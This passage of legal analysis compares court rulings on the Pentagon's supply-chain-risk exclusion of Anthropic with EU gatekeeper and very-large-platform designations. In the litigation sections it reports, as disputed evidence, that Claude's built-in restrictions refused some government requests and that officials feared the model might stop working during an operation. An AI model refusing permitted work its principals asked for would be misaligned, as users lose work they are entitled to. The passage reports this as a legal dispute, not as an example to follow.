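*Retaliation* is government action against someone because of protected speech. A company has to show that it engaged in such speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

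The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech, but argued that a disagreement over contract terms is not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been publicly debating how far a government should go in using powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation.

To establish the motive, Lin relied on what officials wrote and when they wrote it. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in a post one day after Amodei's public refusal. Officials repeated the complaint in the formal paperwork, whose only justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the danger had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, partly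 because Anthropic had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that hard to believe, because the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years while clearing and praising the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, a fear that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed.

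Courts apply a more lenient test when the government acts as an employer or a customer, since it needs some freedom to decide whom it works with. Lin refused to apply that test because Trump's order covered agencies with no military role and Hegseth's ban covered private deals unrelated to the government.

She added that the government would have lost under the lenient test too, because its actions were inconsistent with the fear it stated. Three days before he ordered the label, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defense. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing joint projects that would use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

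On due process, Lin found that the measures had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That ruling required advance notice for such listings, as the same court had done in 2001 for designations of foreign terrorist organizations. Lin found no urgency that would excuse the Pentagon from giving Anthropic advance notice.

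Michael's memorandum rested on a technical mistake that an early answer from Anthropic could have corrected. Michael feared that the company could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that a new version can replace the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government had dropped the claim about remote control by the time Lin ruled. It also could not argue that secrecy had prevented it from giving notice, because it had put its entire file on the public docket.

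Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the words about an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system as referring to covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, but the government suspected Anthropic in particular because it had lost trust in the company. Lin thought that asking questions and insisting on contract terms did not make a supplier an adversary.

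The Pentagon also skipped required steps. Nothing in its file showed that anyone had considered a less intrusive measure, and its letters to Congress left out the required discussion of alternatives. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

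These facts supported Lin's further finding that the decision was arbitrary. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's memorandum justifying it is dated the following Monday. The justification then changed. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

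Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. She also did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit panel had already refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an armed conflict.

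Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's claims in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what it needed. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

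The decision depended on how the court read the definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a trade association of technology companies, gives the fullest account of the majority's answer outside the opinion. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

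On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 allows an official to delay notice when national security urgently requires action. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received the notice on March 4 but did not see the determination until March 19. The Pentagon later reconsidered the exclusion and kept it in place.

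A chance to object after the fact protects a company less than one beforehand, particularly when the file contains an error the company could have corrected. This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with the same court's decision for Hesai five weeks earlier. The urgency exception can explain the difference only if the need was really urgent, yet the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude from its systems.

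Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim by describing the Pentagon's motive differently. In the majority's view, Hegseth excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported stricter AI regulation.

### Is a usage restriction a kind of manipulation?

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in an opinion entirely about the definition. She thought Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as quoted by CCIA. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable would always count as manipulating its own product. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported.

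The text supports arguments on both sides. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 statute where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests that the newer law reaches further, and "extract data" does not imply malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. The majority's definitions would also cover a great deal of ordinary software, since most licenses do not permit every use.

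Henderson's reading seems the better fit for a statute about tampering. But the government's argument is stronger than the dispute over dictionary definitions suggests, because a military that relies on a tool needs to know it will work. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or change a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

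The Pentagon can stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it do so, but it also receives Claude through contractors that build it into their own products. The government said ordinary purchasing rules did not deal adequately with those subcontractors. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that the usual rules on debarred companies cover most subcontracts. However, the rule she quoted exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it might not stop a contractor from using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The subcontractor problem may therefore have been a good reason that the government failed to write down in time.

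Many more outside groups supported Anthropic, including former service secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and several technology trade associations such as CCIA. The trade associations told Lin that contractors did not know whether they had to remove work that Claude had helped produce. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) and others argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards themselves, as design choices. Lin ruled on what Anthropic had said about its limits, but left open whether building those limits into a model is also speech.

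### Why the results differ

The courts split partly because of the difference in wording, which required Lin, but not the D.C. Circuit, to find an "adversary". They also reviewed measures of very different breadth. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government would not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's control over what enters its own supply chain, which is closer to the ban on Kaspersky.

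But Lin and Katsas also interpreted some of the same events differently. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had complained in 2025 that Claude refused some of its requests. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Katsas counted refusals of government requests as evidence that the restrictions were a real obstacle. The dispute about the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question. Lin stressed that Anthropic had taken no action and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. Katsas thought the episode explained why the Pentagon could not be sure of Anthropic as a supplier.

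The judges also considered different kinds of restriction. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were promises in a contract, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas emphasized the values that Anthropic trains into the model, which might make Claude refuse a task whatever the contract says. Both descriptions can be true. The Pentagon's own testing before deployment is the natural way to find out whether those values interfere with military work, and the government gave Lin no evidence that this testing was inadequate.

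How much each court deferred to the government then determined how it treated the uncertainty. Lin thought even the greatest deference requires some concrete basis for suspecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority required less, partly because its definition did not require sabotage. At the May hearing, Katsas suggested setting aside the fear of a "kill switch" and said the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

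That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every advanced language model, including those of the companies that would replace Anthropic. The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The remaining issue was whether it could trust Anthropic, and its lawyer in Washington, Sharon Swingle, spoke of "a very real prospect of new red lines" from the company. That prospect is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker basis for a statutory finding about tampering.

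### Why the attainder clause did little work

The government's actions resembled a bill of attainder in some ways, since it named a company, blamed it in public and imposed a heavy burden without a hearing. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its revenue from defense-related customers by at least half and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet its complaint in San Francisco contained no attainder claim, because the Bill of Attainder Clause restrains legislatures. Congress had passed two general statutes years earlier, and the executive branch chose Anthropic.

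Anthropic had other protections that partly made up for this. Retaliation is easier to prove than a legislature's wish to punish, because the burden shifts to the government once the company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. Anthropic could also use the ordinary arguments against an official's decision, which were no longer available to Kaspersky once Congress named it.

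Congress could do the same to Anthropic. If the next defense spending act barred Claude from military systems by name, the meaning of "manipulate" would no longer matter, and the attainder clause would become relevant. *Kaspersky* suggests the government would probably win that case if the law covered only its own purchases and Congress had built its own record. A ban on private business with Anthropic would be much harder to defend.

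### What the officials' words cost

According to an early analysis on Lawfare, a national-security law site, Claude raised some real concerns about reliability, but Hegseth's public statements might have ruined the government's case before it began. Those statements did much of the damage to the government's case in San Francisco, where Lin used them to show the motive for the exclusion and that Hegseth had decided on the outcome before anyone had examined the risk. The two measures that were hardest to justify, the boycott of Anthropic and the government-wide ban, also began as social media posts.

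Hostile remarks do not always invalidate a government decision. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, sided with the government over an executive order affecting federal employees' unions. The hostile remarks in that case were in talking points issued with the order, and the order itself had a legitimate security purpose and contained nothing retaliatory. Lin distinguished that case because Hegseth and Trump had put their hostility into the measures themselves, and Michael had repeated it in the official justification. In Washington, Katsas was willing to look past what he called "all the crazy rhetoric" because he thought the government still had a sound reason.

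An official's remarks are also a greater legal risk than a legislator's, because one senator does not speak for Congress, while a secretary who signs a decision can hardly claim it was made for someone else's reasons. A regulator designating one AI developer should therefore finish the risk assessment before announcing the result and leave the company's opinions and press interviews out of the assessment. If the regulator has already attacked the company in public, a court may treat even a well-supported finding as an excuse.

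### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case *en banc*, meaning before the full court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied too heavily on a dictionary and that the legislative history points to a different kind of threat. On November 20, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the judges also have reason to step in because the question is new and there is a conflict with Lin's ruling.

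The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the two decisions leave Anthropic in roughly the position MeriTalk described in the spring. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may use it for their other customers.

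## Gatekeeper designations under the EU Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Union adopted in September 2022, relies mostly on numerical thresholds, whereas the statutes the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic let an official judge which supplier posed a risk. A company that passes the thresholds must report itself to the European Commission, which then designates it as a gatekeeper unless the company can show that the figures are misleading. ByteDance, Meta, Apple and the Norwegian browser company Opera have all challenged the Commission's decisions before the EU's General Court. Only Meta had any success, on a single service, because the Commission had not properly explained its decision.

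The EU wrote the DMA because it thought ordinary competition law was too slow for digital platforms. Under that law, authorities act after the harm has happened, often have to prove that a company dominates a market, and can take years. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of duties even if no one has shown that it abused its position. For example, it must let people uninstall its own apps, and if the Commission has listed its browser, it must offer new users a menu of rival browsers. A gatekeeper that disobeys can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026).

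### From three criteria to a designation

The DMA covers ten kinds of *core platform service*, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers and messaging apps. Article 3 sets three qualitative criteria for a gatekeeper. Each comes with a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that follows from stated facts unless the company disproves it. The table below gives the criteria, the numbers that trigger each presumption, and TikTok's figures from *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), the EU General Court's ruling on ByteDance.

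| Criterion | Numbers that trigger the presumption | TikTok and ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states | EU turnover below €7.5 billion every year, but a market value far above €75 billion and a presence in every member state |
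| Important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year | 125 million users and more than 10,000 business users in 2022 |
| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The same user numbers in each of the last three years | Above both numbers in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

The law accepts either turnover or market value because high turnover in the EU shows that a company already makes money from its users there, while a high market value suggests that it soon could.

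A company that meets the quantitative thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate it as a gatekeeper. In a designation decision, the Commission names the company and lists each of its services that counts as an important gateway. The company then has six months to comply with the duties for those services. On September 5, 2023, the Commission designated its first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

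When it notifies the Commission, a company may argue that a service fails the gatekeeper criteria even though it meets the quantitative thresholds. Article 3(5) makes this difficult by requiring arguments that are "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly call into question" the presumption those thresholds create. The arguments must also relate directly to the thresholds, so the Commission may ignore arguments about market definition or the efficiency of the company's conduct.

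The Commission can respond to a company's arguments against designation in three ways, according to *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the ByteDance case. It can accept them at once, as it did for Samsung's web browser, reject them at once, as it did for TikTok, or open a market investigation, as it did for Apple's iMessage and for Microsoft's search engine Bing, its browser Edge and its advertising service. All four of the investigated services stayed off the list. This may only be because the Commission investigates cases it already doubts, but it explains why companies fight so hard for an investigation.

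The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds, under Article 3(8). The Commission must first investigate and show that the company meets the three criteria, considering factors such as network effects, data advantages and how hard it is for users to switch to a rival. It used this route in April 2024 to designate Apple for iPadOS, its tablet operating system. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft for their cloud services.

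Under Article 4, the Commission may reconsider a gatekeeper designation if the facts change substantially or if the decision relied on incomplete or incorrect information. It must check at least every three years that each gatekeeper still meets the criteria, and look for new gatekeepers at least once a year. Companies can therefore enter or leave the class, and the law describes its targets instead of naming them. Judge Sentelle had wanted Congress to take the same approach with the Bell companies.

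### Why ByteDance's rebuttal failed

ByteDance notified the Commission on July 3, 2023, and argued that TikTok was a challenger to the established platforms, not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments without an investigation and designated it a gatekeeper. ByteDance sued that November and asked the General Court to suspend the designation in the meantime. The court refused, and on July 17, 2024 it dismissed the case.

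By then ByteDance accepted that it met the numerical thresholds. Its argument that it had little impact in Europe was plausible, since TikTok's EU business brought in less than 5 percent of the group's worldwide revenue and most of the group's market value came from China. The judges answered that ByteDance could use money made in China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance replied that its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in the EU, but it offered no evidence that these had held TikTok back. The app launched there in its current form in 2018 and had 125 million users four years later.

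ByteDance relied heavily on *multi-homing*, the use of several competing services at once, to argue that TikTok was not an important gateway. About 82 percent of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77 percent were on Facebook, so advertisers could reach most of them elsewhere. Only 48 percent of Instagram's users and 38 percent of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance took this imbalance as a sign that its users were not locked in.

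The judges thought the imbalance arose because Facebook and Instagram already had large audiences in Europe when TikTok arrived. They also found that multi-homing is normal on social networks. In ByteDance's own data, more than 65 percent of each network's users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough to escape designation, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers them.

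ByteDance's figures also covered how many people used other apps but not how much they used them. The Commission had found that people, especially the young, spent more time on TikTok than on other networks, and ByteDance did not dispute this. A business that wants to reach people on TikTok needs a TikTok account, whatever accounts it has elsewhere.

ByteDance's most promising figure was its calculation, presented in court, that TikTok had only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit. That looked similar to the 5.8 percent share of browser use that had helped Microsoft's Edge avoid designation. The judges refused to consider the figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission, and the DMA requires a company to make its whole case with its notification. They also found the comparison unsound, partly because YouTube belongs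 to a different category of service.

The court accepted the Commission's comparison with Facebook and Instagram, which showed that TikTok had grown to about half the size of each. Microsoft's Edge was a tenth the size of Google's Chrome, and its Bing was one twenty-fifth the size of Google's search engine, so ByteDance had failed to show that its situation was comparable to Microsoft's. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU* reports that the court also rejected ByteDance's separate claim of unequal treatment.

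On the third criterion, ByteDance argued that its position was not entrenched because Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, which were both growing fast. The judges noted that TikTok had kept growing too. They also read the DMA as protecting opportunities for companies that are not gatekeepers, so competition among a few giants does not show that a market is open. A company that was a challenger in 2018 could have become a gatekeeper by 2023.

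The Commission won even though the judges found several mistakes in its decision. It had wrongly treated TikTok's low EU turnover as irrelevant and dismissed evidence about advertising on the ground that online advertising is a separate category in the DMA. It had also violated ByteDance's right to be heard by concluding, without first telling the company, that ByteDance had an "ecosystem" of connected services, including the video editor CapCut.

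None of these mistakes changed the result, because the Commission had given other reasons that were sufficient on their own. For instance, it had explained why TikTok would be a gateway even if ByteDance had no ecosystem. A company whose right to be heard was infringed only has to show that a different outcome cannot be ruled out, but ByteDance failed to do so.

ByteDance still got a more generous process than Anthropic did before the Pentagon excluded it. ByteDance had at least four meetings with the Commission before filing its notification. The Commission then sent it a letter with preliminary views, gave it a week to answer, and met with it again before the decision. A week is not long to answer a regulator's first written view of the case, especially when the company cannot add evidence later.

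### Marketplace and the missing explanation

Meta accepted that Facebook, its social network, was an important gateway. It objected to the Commission's decision to list Messenger, its messaging app, and Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods, as separate services. Each listing brings its own set of duties. On June 3, 2026, the General Court upheld the listing of Messenger and annulled that of Marketplace, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026).

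The Messenger claim failed for much the same reasons as ByteDance's case. The judges found that Messenger has its own apps and business tools and works independently of Facebook, so the Commission could treat it as a separate service. The Commission could also count all Messenger users, including people who used Facebook too. Meta had not given the Commission strong enough arguments to require an investigation.

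Marketplace was different because on July 31, 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited the number of items each user could list. The Commission had been using "power sellers" as a proxy for business users, and the limit made that proxy useless. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* (2026), the change could have removed such sellers from the platform. The Commission still relied on data from 2020 to 2022.

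The judges held that this was an error of law. The DMA's user thresholds are based on earlier years, but whether the DMA covers a type of service depends on the facts on the day of the decision. Marketplace could count as an "online intermediation service" only if businesses could use it to offer goods or services to consumers. The Commission's remarks about the effect of the new limit were partly hypothetical and incomplete, so neither Meta nor the court could tell why the Commission believed that businesses would still be selling there.

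The ruling left open whether Marketplace was a gateway in September 2023, and the Commission might have won with a few pages of analysis. Its mistake with Marketplace was more damaging than its mistakes with TikTok because it had no other reason sufficient to support its decision. The Commission must establish that a service belongs to one of the DMA's categories before counting its users, so a gap at that step undermines the rest of the analysis.

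Meta gained little from the judgment. The Commission had already ended Marketplace's designation in April 2025 because the service no longer met the threshold, and it called the judgment's effect "limited", as Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports. The General Court ruled anyway because the designation had legal consequences for Meta while it lasted, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Court gives guidance on EU Digital Markets Act 'gatekeeper' designations*.

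The judgment seems to leave companies little room to avoid regulation by redesigning a service just before a decision. A redesign that really removes business users also removes the reason for regulating the service. If the change is only cosmetic, the Commission can say so and explain why, which it failed to do for Marketplace. The DMA also forbids companies to split up a service to stay below the thresholds.

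### What Apple could not challenge

Apple runs separate versions of its App Store for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions. It argued that these were five services and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The General Court rejected that argument and the rest of Apple's case on July 8, 2026, according to *Judgment of the General Court in Joined Cases T-1079/23, T-1080/23* (2026), another press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. All the stores connect app developers with users, and the differences between them come mainly from the devices. If Apple had won, a company could have reduced its numbers by counting one service as several.

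Apple also challenged the DMA's interoperability rule, Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products and services work with its operating system. The judges refused to consider whether that rule was lawful, because it was neither the legal basis for designating Apple nor directly connected to the designation.

A company can use its appeal against designation to contest the test for becoming a gatekeeper, but not the duties that follow. To contest a duty, it has to challenge a decision that applies it, such as a fine. Most duties start six months after designation, so a company may have to comply with a duty for a long time before a judge considers whether it is lawful. Apple says the DMA "goes beyond what is lawful and proportionate", but it will need another case to test that claim about the interoperability rule.

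Under the attainder clause, American courts reviewing a law that names a company have to examine the burden and the choice of target together. The EU separates the two questions, which is tidier, but as a result the court reviewing a designation may never consider how heavy its consequences are.

Apple's third claim concerned iMessage. The Commission had investigated the service and decided in February 2024 not to list it, but still classified it as a messaging service of a kind that the DMA covers. Apple wanted that classification removed. The judges held the claim inadmissible because the classification alone imposed no duties on Apple.

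### A rival asks for a designation

In February 2024, after an investigation, the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser. It concluded that Edge met the numerical thresholds but was not an important gateway. Opera challenged the decision because designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users a choice of browsers, probably including Opera's. The General Court dismissed the case on September 2, 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026).

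The court first agreed that Opera could sue, although the decision was about another company. Opera showed direct and individual concern because it competed closely with Edge and had about as many users, so a choice screen could have brought it many new users. The Commission objected that Opera had answered its questionnaire late and incompletely. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), the judges did not hold this against Opera because the DMA gives competitors no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission asks them.

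The judges accepted that Edge was used too little to be an important gateway. In December 2022 it accounted for 5.8 percent of web page views in Europe, against 59 percent for Chrome and 22 percent for Apple's Safari. Opera pointed out that Edge was much stronger on personal computers. On Windows machines it had 20 to 30 percent of browsing time, though Chrome had 50 to 60 percent. The judges replied that the DMA treats web browsers as a single category regardless of the device.

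Opera's best argument was that Microsoft gives Edge advantages no rival can match. Edge comes installed on Windows and sits on the taskbar, and Microsoft has shown a discouraging message to people who use Edge to download another browser. The judges did not dispute this, but they reasoned that an advantage matters according to its effect, and Edge had stayed far behind Chrome despite these advantages.

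The court also accepted a less convincing reason, that Microsoft does not control Blink, the open-source software Edge uses to display web pages. Microsoft could in principle modify its own copy, but the judges thought it had little incentive to do so, because it had adopted Blink after websites stopped working well with its own software. This reasoning describes Microsoft's present interests more than the limits of its control, and the usage figures would probably have been enough on their own.

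Opera also wanted the Commission to judge Microsoft's rebuttal using the factors for companies below the quantitative thresholds, such as network effects and lock-in. The court held that the two routes are separate. A company that meets the thresholds has to disprove the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the investigation should take about five months. If a company is below the thresholds, the Commission has to make the case for designation and has about twelve months to do so.

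In a rebuttal investigation, the Commission must still act diligently and impartially and look for relevant facts it could reasonably obtain, so it cannot rely only on what the company submits. When it investigated Edge, it sent questionnaires to competitors, website owners and software developers, and fewer than a third of the business users and others who replied thought Edge important or crucial. The Commission never conducted this kind of inquiry for ByteDance, and ByteDance's appeal is partly about whether it should have.

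### Germany's version

Germany's own designation system predates the DMA and relies less on numerical thresholds. Section 19a of the German competition act, in force since January 2021, lets the Federal Cartel Office declare that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". The office considers the company's market power, finances, access to data and influence over other firms' access to customers. The declaration lasts five years and does not itself forbid anything, so the office must prohibit particular practices separately. Companies appeal directly to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which upheld the designations of Amazon in April 2024 and Apple in March 2025. In Amazon's case the court held that the office need not prove a concrete danger to competition, only that the company has the strategic and competitive means to create one.

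### How much a company has to prove

The General Court has left the DMA's designation rules intact in all four companies' cases. It annulled one listing because of flaws in the Commission's reasoning. ByteDance's appeal gives the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, its first chance to change the rules. A panel of 15 judges heard the appeal on May 12, 2026.

ByteDance told the judges that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its argument rests on the structure of Article 3(5). The first part lets a company try to show that, exceptionally, it does not meet the criteria. A later part lets the Commission open an investigation if a company's arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. ByteDance reads these as two tests. It argues that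 initial evidence raising doubts should be enough for an investigation, and that only at the end should the company have to show it is not a gatekeeper.

The General Court had treated them as one test. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. The Commission defended that reading at the hearing. It also said it has some discretion over whether to investigate, while ByteDance argued that it must investigate once a company meets the test.

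The two sides also argued again about multi-homing. ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. This part of the appeal faces an additional obstacle because it depends largely on facts, and the Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law.

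On October 15 Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. An advocate general is a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, and the judges may disagree with it. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), a critical analysis by a competition lawyer, reports that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard, though he called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" there "unfortunate". His own wording requires a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses".

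He agreed with ByteDance on one point. If a company's arguments meet the standard, the Commission "cannot reject those arguments without opening a market investigation", even though Article 3(5) says only that it "may" open one. A court could then annul a designation if the Commission had wrongly refused to investigate, which would help future companies but would help ByteDance only if the judges also thought its evidence strong enough.

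Schrepel objects that the DMA reverses the usual rules of competition law on almost every point of proof. When the Commission accuses a company of abusing a dominant position, the Commission bears the burden of proof and must analyze the company's evidence, and the company may introduce new evidence in court. Under the DMA, the company bears the burden, must meet a high standard, and must submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ruling on ByteDance.

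Using a different standard of proof for designations than for cases about wrongdoing and fines is easier to defend than it may seem, because a designation does not accuse a company of anything. It identifies the company as large and important, and the company usually has the best data on its own users. The Commission also has to decide within weeks, which would be impossible if it had to prove each case from the beginning. Applying the standard from cases about wrongdoing would defeat the purpose of having thresholds.

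The ban on later evidence is harder to justify. A company has to guess which figures will matter before it has heard the Commission's objections, and a wrong guess can hurt its case, as ByteDance's did when it failed to supply a market share in time. The General Court allows new evidence on points that a company had no chance to address earlier, but not from a company that merely misjudged what the Commission would find persuasive. The risk is greater when the Commission refuses to investigate, because an investigation would have given the company time to fill the gaps in its evidence.

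Even if ByteDance wins on the standard, the appeal may have only a modest practical effect. The judges asked at the hearing whether the two tests would really lead to different results, and Wolters Kluwer's commentary agrees that they might not, because "manifestly" already requires unmistakably clear evidence. A lower standard could still help a company close to the thresholds get the investigation that ByteDance was refused. The advocate general's opinion covers only part of the appeal, so the Court must decide the rest without one. By early December 2026, the Court had not ruled and TikTok remained a designated gatekeeper.

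## EU thresholds for very large platforms and for the most powerful AI models

The Digital Markets Act lets a company argue that its numbers are misleading, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), a companion law on illegal and harmful content that the EU adopted a month later, does not. Once an online platform or search engine averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the Commission must designate it as "very large" under the DSA, which brings extra duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that an AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, but lets the developer try to prove otherwise. The General Court has ruled on three companies' challenges to the platform threshold, and those rulings are a good guide to how EU judges would treat the threshold for AI models.

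### What happens at 45 million users

Every online platform has some duties under the DSA. A very large one must also assess the risks its service creates for society, such as the sale of dangerous goods or harm to elections, and take steps to reduce them. It has to pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user, publish an archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to some of its data and pay the Commission an annual fee. The Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal scholar's guide to the law. A platform is no longer classed as very large once it has stayed below 45 million users for a year.

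On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit had declared 57.2 million EU users and Roblox 46.6 million, and that their duties start at the end of December. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* puts the total number of designated services at 28. OpenAI can therefore have duties under the DSA because of how many people use ChatGPT, and separate duties under the AI Act because of how it trained the underlying models.

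### Disputes about the count

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site through a "Partner Programme". The DSA covers only the Partner Programme, because a shop that sells its own goods is not publishing anyone else's information. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando estimated around 30 million, based on the Partner Programme's share of sales.

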